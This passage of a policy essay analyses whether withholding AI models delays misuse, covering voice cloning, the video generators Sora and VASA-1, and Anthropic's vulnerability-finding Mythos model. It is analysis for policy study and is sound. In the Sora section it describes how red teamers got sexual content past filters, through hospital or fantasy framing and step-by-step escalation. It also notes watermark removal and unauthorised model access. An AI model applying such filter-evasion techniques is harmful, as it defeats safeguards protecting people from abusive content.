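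Legislators did more than the banks, but they had mostly started before OpenAI's preview. Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from unauthorised AI imitation, eight days before the preview. On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. It had opened an inquiry the previous November, but the calls very likely sped up the ruling.

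More laws followed the preview. California and Illinois passed laws on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses in the second half of 2024. Senators introduced the NO FAKES Act, which would create a national right over such copies, but had to reintroduce it in April 2025. This timing fits OpenAI's hopes, but other explanations fit at least as well. Performers' unions were already campaigning on the subject before the preview, and senators had circulated a draft of the NO FAKES Act in October 2023.

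One of OpenAI's preset voices may have drawn more attention to the issue than the preview did. In May 2024, the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that a ChatGPT voice called Sky sounded eerily like her and called for legislation. OpenAI said it had hired a different actor and had not meant to imitate Johansson, but it withdrew the voice.

OpenAI may have had more influence in private. It says that from the summer of 2023 it demonstrated Voice Engine to policymakers "at the highest levels" in several countries, but it did not name them or say what they did afterwards. If those meetings contributed to the laws that followed, OpenAI did not need the public preview for that purpose. Private meetings also let a developer warn a government without telling its rivals.

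Older laws can also restrict who gets access to voice cloning. In June 2026, xAI offered its service throughout the United States except in Illinois, according to a copy of its documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) published. The most likely reason is the state's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written permission before they collect a person's voiceprint and lets people sue companies that don't.

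## What happened with withheld video generators?

Unlike voice cloning, good video generation was not yet available to the public when companies first withheld it. Meta and Google did so in autumn 2022, when they announced systems that turn a written description into a short video. When OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024, rivals were close enough behind that they were selling their own generators before OpenAI had finished testing it.

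### Meta's and Google's generators of 2022

Captioned videos were scarce in 2022, so Meta's researchers trained *Make-A-Video* without them (Singer, Polyak and colleagues, 2022). They first trained a model on 2.3 billion captioned pictures from LAION, the volunteer group that DALL-E had inspired, and the model learned what a described scene looks like. They then added layers linking each frame to the next and trained them on about 20 million clips without captions, from which the model learned how things move. All the data was public, which the researchers said made their work easier to reproduce.

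Google announced its own system within a week of Meta's Make-A-Video. Google Research's *Imagen Video* describes a chain of models that starts with 16 tiny frames and ends with 5.3 seconds of high-definition video. Google withheld the model and its code because people could use it to make fake, hateful or explicit videos, and because it had trained the model partly on "problematic data". Its filters caught much of the explicit and violent material but not social biases. Google was therefore worried about more than deliberate misuse, since a model trained on biased data can also produce offensive videos for users who never asked for them. The Decoder reported that Meta withheld Make-A-Video for similar reasons.

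Outsiders had a crude substitute within six months. In March 2023, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of a model called ModelScope, which became famous for a grotesque clip of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti. In October, *VideoCrafter1* (2023) introduced an open model that produced sharper video, at 1024 by 576 pixels. The paper said that Google's and Meta's systems remained closed and that the field still lacked a good open model for high-resolution video. The public waited about a year for a roughly comparable model. The delay may not have prevented much harm, since a silent clip of a few seconds would probably have fooled few people. Google never released Imagen Video, but it now sells a successor, Veo.

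### Microsoft's talking faces

VASA-1, which Microsoft announced in April 2024, is the clearest case of a company withholding a video generator because of the risk of misuse. It turns one photograph and a recording of speech into a video of the person in the photograph saying those words. *VASA-1* (2024) reports 40 frames a second after a 170-millisecond delay, which is fast enough for a live call, on a desktop computer with a single graphics card. Running costs were therefore not a reason to withhold it.

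Microsoft's researchers acknowledged that people could use the system for impersonation. The Stack quotes them as having "no plans to release an online demo, API, product" or further technical details until they were certain that people would use it responsibly and within proper regulations. Biometric Update was unimpressed and repeated a comparison to inventing dynamite and then warning that somebody might blow things up.

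The paper also shows that VASA-1 would be cheap to copy. Microsoft trained the system in about ten days on one workstation with four graphics processors. That is about 960 processor-hours, or less than $1,000 at a rental price of a dollar an hour. The two main networks together have about 229 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the largest GPT-2. A version trained on a tenth of the clips still matched lips to speech better than the older systems Microsoft tested. Anyone hoping to copy VASA-1 needed skill and code more than money. *JoyVASA* (2024), which cites VASA-1, presented a talking-face system with public code seven months after VASA-1 appeared.

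Fraudsters were already using fake video before Microsoft announced its model. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues.

Microsoft used VASA-1 to help detect forged videos without releasing the model. It trained a detector that distinguished VASA-1's videos from real ones with 97.8% accuracy. In early tests, adding VASA-1's output to the training data also made general detectors better at spotting other forgeries.

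### What OpenAI showed of Sora and what it left out

OpenAI previewed Sora on 15 February 2024 with videos up to a minute long. Its announcement, *Sora*, says that the company chose which videos to show but did not modify them. OpenAI admitted that Sora could confuse left and right, or show someone biting a cookie without leaving a bite mark. It said it was sharing the work early to get feedback from outsiders and give the public a sense of what was coming.

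*Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI's technical report, explains the general method. OpenAI compressed each video and cut it into patches, each covering a small area for a short time. It added noise to the patches and trained a transformer to recover the clean ones. A second model wrote detailed captions for the training videos. OpenAI also showed the same scenes generated at several points in training, and their quality improved markedly as training used more computing power.

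OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, how much computing power it had used or where the training videos came from. Rivals still learned that a known design would produce much better video with enough spending.

OpenAI had several reasons to delay releasing Sora. *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern* (Hetzner, 2024) reports an interview in which OpenAI's chief technology officer said the company would not release anything it lacked confidence in "when it comes to how it might affect global elections". She also said Sora was "much, much more expensive" to run than DALL-E. According to Business Standard, she expected to release Sora that year, perhaps within a few months.

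Legal risk may have been one reason OpenAI waited to release Sora, but this is a guess, because the company did not give that reason. Murati could not say whether OpenAI had trained Sora on YouTube videos. *The New York Times* was already suing the company over copyright, and a paid product might have attracted more lawsuits than a preview.

OpenAI released Sora on 9 December, 34 days after the US election, and by then it had built a much faster version, Sora Turbo. Either the election being over or the faster version could explain the timing, so the release date doesn't show which reason mattered most.

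### The early users and the leak

OpenAI gave early access to Sora to artists, filmmakers and red teamers, specialists who try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) says that more than 300 users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests in nine months. The red teamers found that requests set in a hospital or a fantasy world could get sexual content past the filters. They also found that they could start with the most worrying video they could get and build on it step by step until it showed something the filters would have blocked as a single request. OpenAI added protections in response.

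The artists said a visible watermark was awkward for their work, so OpenAI decided to weaken that safeguard by letting paying users download videos without it. Artists are sensible people to ask about a creative tool, but they naturally push for fewer restrictions, and someone who investigates forgeries might have advised keeping the watermark.

On 26 November, some of the artists posted a web page that let anyone use Sora, along with a letter accusing OpenAI of using them as unpaid testers and for publicity. They also complained that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, according to Goldman's *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (2024). Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024) reports that more than 600 artists signed the letter.

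The artists had leaked access to Sora, not its weights. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) explains that their page passed requests to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could therefore end the leak by cutting off its early users, and it did so after about three hours, according to Futurism's *Sora Wounds*.

### Who released first?

The artists' letter recommended four open-weight alternatives to Sora: CogVideoX, Mochi 1, LTX Video and Pyramid Flow. All four had appeared since February, as had several commercial services.

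| Public release in 2024 | System | Developer | Days after Sora's preview | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Open-Sora 1.0 | HPC-AI Tech | 32 | Yes |
| 6 June | Kling | Kuaishou | 112 | No |
| 12 June | Dream Machine | Luma AI | 118 | No |
| 1 July | Gen-3 Alpha | Runway | 137 | No |
| 6 August | CogVideoX | Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University | 173 | Yes |
| About 1 September | video-01 (Hailuo) | MiniMax | About 199 | No |
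| 10 October | Pyramid Flow | Peking University, Kuaishou and others | 238 | Yes |
| 22 October | Mochi 1 | Genmo | 250 | Yes |
| 22 November | LTX Video | Lightricks | 281 | Yes |
| 3 December | HunyuanVideo | Tencent | 292 | Yes |
| 9 December | Sora | OpenAI | 298 | No |

These systems varied in quality. Open-Sora 1.0 made blurry clips of a few seconds, and none of the others matched the minute-long videos in OpenAI's preview. The version of Sora that OpenAI released didn't match them either, as its videos were limited to 20 seconds. Kling was at first open only to applicants with Chinese telephone numbers, and became available worldwide in late July. Anyone could use Luma's generator from 12 June, so people willing to use a website had a good substitute about four months after OpenAI's preview.

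People who needed a model's weights waited longer. If Tencent's HunyuanVideo was the first open-weight model in Sora's class, they waited 292 days after OpenAI announced Sora. Tencent reported that its reviewers preferred HunyuanVideo overall to the generators from Runway and Luma. OpenAI released Sora six days after HunyuanVideo came out.

### Did Sora prompt its rivals?

Sora clearly prompted two of the open projects. HPC-AI Tech named its model after Sora. Researchers at Peking University and the company Rabbitpre started the separate Open-Sora Plan about two weeks after the preview and said they aimed to reproduce Sora. Kuaishou, which runs a large Chinese video app, said Kling's technical approach was similar to Sora's.

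Other developers were already working on video generation. Runway had been selling it since 2023, and the Tsinghua researchers had published CogVideo, the predecessor of CogVideoX, in 2022. Singer and colleagues compared Make-A-Video with it. Kuaishou probably had a project under way too, since four months is very little time to gather the data, train a large model and open a service.

Bill Peebles, who helped lead the Sora project, had already published its design, the diffusion transformer, with Saining Xie before OpenAI applied it to video. DeepLearning.AI's *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* notes that another recent paper had tried the design on video, but credits Sora with showing that it worked well. According to Midha and Ermon's *Beyond Uncanny Valley* (2024), the results surprised even other people building such systems. Midha is a technology investor who gains from excitement about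 AI, but the rush towards similar designs supports the claim.

The preview probably changed what rivals built and how much they spent more often than it led them to start building video generators. The Open-Sora teams are the main exception.

### Why video was expensive to copy, and for how long

Video generators need far more computing than voice cloners because a transformer compares every patch of a video with every other. Suppose a still picture has 1,000 patches and a compressed ten-second clip has 60 times as many, or 60,000. The picture requires 1,000², or a million, comparisons, while the clip requires 60,000², or 3.6 billion, which is 3,600 times as many.

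Meta's researchers avoided most of this work by comparing patches within each frame, then comparing each patch only with those at the same position in other frames. With *s* patches in a frame and *f* frames, the number of comparisons falls from

*(s × f)²* to *f × s² + s × f²*

or from 3.6 billion to about 64 million in the example. The drawback is that an object moving across the picture changes position, so the model finds it harder to keep the object looking the same. A developer who wants better motion has to pay for more of the comparisons.

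Training on millions of clips multiplies that cost, which at first excluded the kind of students who had copied GPT-2, but not Kuaishou or Tencent, which had plenty of money, processors and video. Once companies like these published their weights, others could use the models without paying to train them. Training also became cheaper. In March 2025, the Open-Sora team at HPC-AI Tech reported spending about $200,000 to train a model it considered good enough for commercial use. That is four times the value of the computing the Brown students used for GPT-2, but well within a small company's budget. By November, *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) offered two sizes of open model for ten-second videos, the smaller with only 2 billion parameters.

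Running a video model remains slow. *CDG-MAE* (2025), a paper on training image-recognition systems, reports that Wan2.1, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, needs nine minutes on one data-centre processor to make a five-second clip. The researchers decided not to use it because making the 1.3 million clips they wanted would have taken their eight processors over 1,000 days. A propagandist who wants one good clip would pay only 30 cents, if the processor costs $2 an hour. High running costs are therefore a much bigger obstacle for a company that serves millions of people than for an individual who wants to deceive them.

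### What did the ten months achieve?

OpenAI used part of the delay to build filters. At launch it barred users under 18, blocked sexual deepfakes and let only a small group of testers upload pictures of real people. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) adds that the service was unavailable in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. In a test with about 500 artificial requests, a filter for deceptive election videos caught 98% of violations, and 89% of the requests it flagged were violations. Artificial requests may be easier to recognise than those of a determined forger. The filter also arrived a month after the American election.

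The public got less help with detection than the February announcement had suggested. OpenAI had said it was building a classifier to recognise Sora's videos. In December it described a search tool for its own investigators, which journalists and election officials could not use. It also attached C2PA metadata, a signed record of where a file came from. This helps honest users prove that a video is artificial, but a forger can remove the record by filming the screen.

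Governments also acted during those months, though mostly on plans that predated Sora's preview. In September 2024, California passed a bill, introduced that January, requiring large AI companies to label generated pictures, video and audio and offer free detection tools. European negotiators had agreed on the labelling rules in the EU's AI Act in December 2023. The preview may have strengthened support for such laws.

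Little AI video appeared during the election. Meta reported that AI-made content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024. Fact-checkers miss some fakes, but the figure suggests that propagandists found little use for the video generators already on sale. Kling, Luma, Runway and MiniMax were all available before November, so OpenAI's decision to withhold Sora can't explain why so little appeared, though it may have spared the company blame for any fakes that did.

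Three days after Sora's release, Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, argued in *OpenAI's Sora Is Here* (2024) that much work remained to prepare for convincing fake video, but that there was still time to do it.

### Sora 2 and misuse after release

OpenAI announced Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and opened it the same day, by invitation, through an app for sharing short videos with sound. It had withheld the original Sora, a much weaker model, for ten months. *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025) compared the original to GPT-1, the primitive forerunner of GPT-2. By the time Sora 2 came out, Google was already selling a video generator with sound, so OpenAI would have lost customers by a long delay without keeping much from the public.

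OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards. People could put another user in their videos only with that user's consent, and the app did not allow depictions of public figures without their permission. Downloaded videos carried a moving watermark. In OpenAI's tests, its filters blocked between 95% and 99.7% of prohibited videos, depending on the category.

Outsiders soon got different results from OpenAI's own tests. For NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, asked Sora 2 to illustrate 20 false news stories. It made videos for 16 of them, 11 on the first attempt. One showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots, a story that Russian propagandists had already spread. With only 20 stories, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, but even 56% is high. OpenAI's published tests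 covered political persuasion and extremism but had no category for fake news reports, which may explain the difference.

NewsGuard's researchers also removed the watermark with a free online tool in about four minutes. Even with the watermark still on, three Sora videos that supposedly showed police pepper-spraying left-wing protesters got millions of views, and many viewers seemed to believe them.

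OpenAI changed some rules after complaints. In October 2025 it stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his family's request, because some users had made disrespectful ones. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI tends to "release something and apologize afterwards", and that it responds mainly when famous people object.

OpenAI decided to close Sora because of its cost. It announced the closure in March 2026, when the service was using a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Disney had pledged to invest $1 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal involving Sora, but VentureBeat (2026) relayed a report that the deal was off. OpenAI closed the app on 26 April and scheduled the API to close on 24 September, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown*. The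 research team moved to simulating the physical world for robots. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that OpenAI intends to bring the model back.

Closing one service does not affect people who run open-weight models on their own machines, and they seem to be responsible for the worst documented misuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. It said offenders appeared to be training freely available models further on abuse material. Sora's filters could not have stopped this, and neither could a longer delay by OpenAI once other developers had published their models' weights.

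## Does withholding work better when defenders can repair what the model finds?

Withholding a text generator or a voice cloner can delay misuse, but people will be about as easy to fool when a similar model appears. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that software is different because its makers can repair a flaw. Attackers then can't use that flaw against anyone who installs the repair, however good their tools become. A delay of a few months can therefore give lasting protection if defenders use it to make repairs.

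Defenders have to find a flaw before attackers do, the software's maintainers have to write a repair (a patch), and users have to install it. Count each flaw on each user's machine as one opening for an attacker. Suppose defenders use a withheld model to find 60% of the flaws that attackers would later find with it, maintainers patch half of those, and 80% of users install the patches. Then

*0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24*

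and the delay has closed about a quarter of the openings. If defenders had found every flaw and nothing else had changed, it would have closed only 40%. A better model therefore does little for software that nobody has time to patch.

### Dan Kaminsky's thirty days

Security researchers handle this problem through coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) describes the usual convention. The finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details 90 days after discovering the flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry, and the wait after a patch gives users time to install it. But users have to be told to install the patch, which also alerts attackers that there is a flaw to look for.

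The best-known example is a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numeric addresses. When somebody types a website's name, a server requests the address from other servers and stores the answer for a while. In 2008, the server checked that an answer was genuine mainly by an identification number between 0 and 65,535. A forger who guessed the number and delivered a fake answer before the real one arrived could send visitors to his own site.

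Specialists already knew about this trick, but a forger who failed had to wait until the server discarded the genuine answer, often a day later. Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found a way to try again at once. He was looking for a better way to stream video at the time, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008). If a forger can send 100 fake answers before the real one arrives, his chance of success is 100 in 65,536, so he needs about 655 attempts on average. That takes nearly two years at one attempt a day, but about a minute at ten attempts a second.

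Kaminsky and the main software makers began planning a patch in secret in March 2008 and released it on 8 July. Patched servers also varied a second number, the port, which the forger had to guess too. Because there were about 64,000 possible ports, the average attack in the example would take seven weeks of continuous effort instead of a minute. The patch still had known shortcomings, and Edge (2008) warned in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* that attackers might exploit them.

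On the day of the patch, Kaminsky announced the flaw but withheld the details. He planned to reveal them at a conference in August, about 30 days later, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public. According to CGISecurity's *DNS Vulnerability Leaked By Matasano Security After Being Asked Not To* (2008), he feared that speculation would teach criminals to use the flaw before operators had fixed their servers.

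The secret lasted 13 days. On 21 July, Halvar Flake, an expert in taking programs apart to see how they work, posted a guess about it on his blog. In *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, a message to a security mailing list, natron (2008) judged the guess close but incomplete. Matasano, a company Kaminsky had briefed in advance, then published an explanation that filled the gaps. It removed the post and apologised the same day, eWeek reported, but people had already saved copies.

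The software makers had kept the secret for about 16 weeks before the announcement. Afterwards, every specialist knew that DNS contained a serious flaw, and the patch gave them a clue about where to look. But Kaminsky's silence would not have protected networks as well, because operators all over the world had to install the patch and needed a reason to hurry. By August, according to eWeek's *DNS Flaw Underscores Danger of Taking Web Security for Granted*, his figures suggested that a significant number of companies had installed it. Giving up some secrecy to get those repairs was probably worthwhile, because the patch was ready on the day he spoke.

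### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced the same problem on a larger scale in 2026, when most of the patches did not exist yet. News of Claude Mythos Preview also leaked in March, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Powers Project Glasswing Cybersecurity Consortium* (2026), a summary of reporting by Wired. A leaked draft described the model as far ahead of any other at attacking software, so outsiders had at least a week's notice of the capability before Anthropic announced it.

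On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and said it would report its findings within 90 days. It also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

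Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in an operating system known for its security for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had patched both before the announcement.

Anthropic's researchers worried more about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos could turn flaws into working attacks and join several of them into a complete break-in, which was one of their main reasons for starting with Project Glasswing instead of a general release. This skill helps attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs a method that works, while a defender can start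 repairing a flaw once they know where it is.

Anthropic's announcement was a vaguer hint than Kaminsky's. Kaminsky had pointed to one part of one system, and a specialist came close to working out the flaw in less than two weeks. Anthropic said that AI could find serious flaws in almost any large program. A criminal could not do much with that information without a comparable model, though a rival AI company could.

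### How many flaws did anyone fix?

By 22 May, about 50 partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed in total. The best figure on repairs comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times as many patches as usual into its latest release. Companies like these employ the people who write the patches and can send the fixes to users quickly.

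Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and keeps a public count of the results. Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists, reproduced the count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated it on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
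| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the backlog of reported but unpatched flaws also grew, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At three a day, maintainers would need about four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

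That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic does not hear of every patch, and some reports don't need one. Outside security firms had checked only 1,862 of the reported flaws, while Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, sometimes at their request. Some of those 3,225 will turn out to be false alarms. Maintainers also seem to patch the worst flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 reports that Anthropic classed as high or critical severity, or 14%, compared with about 2% of the rest.

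Anthropic also reported in May that maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. That average presumably covers only the flaws they had already patched, and the others may take much longer.

The main shortage is of people to reproduce each flaw, judge how bad it is, write to the maintainers and help design a patch that breaks nothing else. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes maintainers as under more stress than ever, partly because of the number of AI-generated reports they already receive, and presents access to Mythos as a way to help them cope. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but Anthropic had reported fewer than a third of those to maintainers, largely because there were too few people to handle them.

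Anthropic's figures for a weaker, publicly available model support this explanation. In three weeks that spring, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By November, open-source maintainers were known to have patched less than a third as many in response to Anthropic's reports. The businesses were fixing their own code, so they did not have to persuade a busy maintainer elsewhere to do it. Anthropic did not say how serious those flaws were, but companies could do a lot to make their software safer in 2026 without Mythos.

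In an outside review in September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's headline figures with the ledger where the company posts its hash commitments. Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws, but he could find only 202 in the ledger. Anthropic had updated the ledger just twice, which may explain part of the difference. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws and so has some interest in finding fault with a free list, but readers can check his counts.

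Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. An earlier VulnCheck review describes one case in which the security company Aisle found a flaw in a widely used encryption library and supplied the fix well before Anthropic reported it. Users were protected sooner, but this also means that Anthropic was not the only one able to find such flaws. If a flaw sits in Anthropic's queue for months, a criminal might find it in the meantime.

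A patch protects only those who install it. Anthropic noted in June that much of the real harm comes from publicly known flaws that some users have not patched. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out how to attack machines that still run the old one. Browsers mostly update themselves, so Mozilla's fixes reached users quickly, but a hospital that must test every update on its equipment may stay exposed for months.

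### How long did defenders have?

In April, people outside the programme gained access to Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic could cut them off because they had got in through the hosted service. But each new partner brings employees and contractors whose accounts somebody might misuse, so access becomes harder to control as the programme expands to protect more organisations.

OpenAI soon restricted some of its own models. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security specialists that spring, and later limited GPT-5.6 to a preview at the US government's request. Anthropic had made its decision independently, but OpenAI's preview showed that officials were beginning to influence who could use a new model.

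Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for the general public, went on sale 63 days after the Mythos announcement. Eighteen days before that release, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. Outsiders could not easily tell whether it had finished the safeguards in that time or accepted weaker ones than it had hoped for.

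If Fable 5's safeguards worked, most attackers still had to wait for a comparable model without them. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. At that pace, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would have arrived between early August and early November, though a particular model could depart from the general trend in either direction. But by the end of that period, maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, so most were probably still there when attackers got a tool that could find them.

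Governments and companies also warned that little time was left. In June, intelligence agencies from five English-speaking countries said of AI-powered attacks that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter urging everyone to use what they called the "defenders' window" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Many of the signatories sell security products or AI, but the institute's tests also suggested that time was short.

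OpenAI had caught up by the autumn. On 1 September it said its Astra model had reached the level of cybersecurity risk it calls "critical". Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. OpenAI had taken a similar approach with Voice Engine, selling it while restricting voice cloning.

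In April, the AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos could not reliably carry out attacks on well-protected networks without human help, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* recounts. On 1 December, the institute reported that OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The network's builders had hardened it and had not planted any way in, so both Astra models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

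The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards off and no defenders trying to stop them, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. Even so, defenders can't prepare only for models as capable as Mythos. Project Glasswing could make software permanently safer against one generation of models, but its patches cover only flaws that have already been found. A stronger model may find others, which defenders would then have to fix.

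### Withholding a discovery instead of a model

Anthropic and OpenAI have also withheld discoveries made with their models. In July 2026, Anthropic described two attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. Its researchers had found them using Mythos Preview. One weakened a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other improved an attack on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them endangered nobody.

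Later discoveries were more dangerous. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to make public. They named no algorithm and published neither their methods nor the exact dates of the discoveries. A rival who knew how quickly a model had found a weakness could estimate how hard the search was.

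Outsiders therefore have little to check. The most useful confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which American officials had briefed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes him as saying the discovery was new and valid. He agreed with the companies that it posed no immediate threat.

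A repair for these weaknesses already exists. Standards bodies have spent years preparing for quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. The replacement methods, called post-quantum cryptography, rely on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for them. A bank can therefore switch to the new methods without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, whereas the maintainer of a program must learn where a flaw is before repairing it. Keeping the details secret therefore hinders defenders unusually little in the cryptography case.

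However, the switch takes much longer than an ordinary patch. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the weaknesses are, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, and other organisations will probably take longer. Nor can a repair protect messages that an eavesdropper has already intercepted and stored, since the eavesdropper can use a weakness on them after learning of it later.

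The secrecy also caused confusion. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that AI companies and officials had discussed the companies' progress since the summer and kept it quiet for months. Rumours then spread, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces some of them to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were withholding major results. People began to say that AI had "cracked" encryption, which Mowshowitz thinks was wrong.

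On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one notice, but the same day joined two other federal bodies in saying there was no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that conflicting warnings like these unsettled financial markets. Bitcoin owners, for example, could not tell whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics that protects their money. In his announcement, Kaminsky at least told operators which patch to install and where.

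### Should the research itself stop?

Besides wanting secrecy, the NSA apparently asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. He adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause and defended testing their models for such abilities before release.

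Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully but not slow the search for them. She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She welcomes close coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers, especially when defenders need time to respond. But people trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that a discovery in mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.

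The joint statement contains some evidence for her view. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third with a comparable model could probably do so too. A pause at American companies would not stop a foreign laboratory from looking. But it would leave less for a thief to steal, and it might be worth having if foreign laboratories are many months behind and organisations use those months to switch.

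Much depends on what the researchers are trying to break. There is already a reason to abandon the old cryptographic methods, and replacements exist, so finding more ways to attack the old ones adds little protection. Testing the replacements is far more useful, because discovering a flaw in them would be far less disruptive before everyone has switched. Anthropic's published work on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the new standards, was a test of this kind, and a pause covering all cryptography would have stopped it too.

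### Who gets protected first?

When Anthropic chose its partners, it also decided who would get a head start. It had a reasonable case for starting with the makers of widely used software. If the Linux Foundation's developers repair a flaw, everyone who runs Linux can install the repair, even if they are outside Project Glasswing and have no access to Mythos.

Partners also get benefits that they do not share. Anthropic reports that one partner bank used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Two of the original partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services, and early experience with the model may give them an advantage over smaller competitors. A non-partner company that writes its own software gets neither the model nor patches from anyone else, though attackers may eventually search that software with a comparable model.

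The first partners were mostly large American companies. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Cyber Magazine (2026), and said it was working with the US and allied governments to choose more. Most countries still have no partner. People there can install patches for shared software, but there may be nobody looking for flaws in their local banking or electricity systems.

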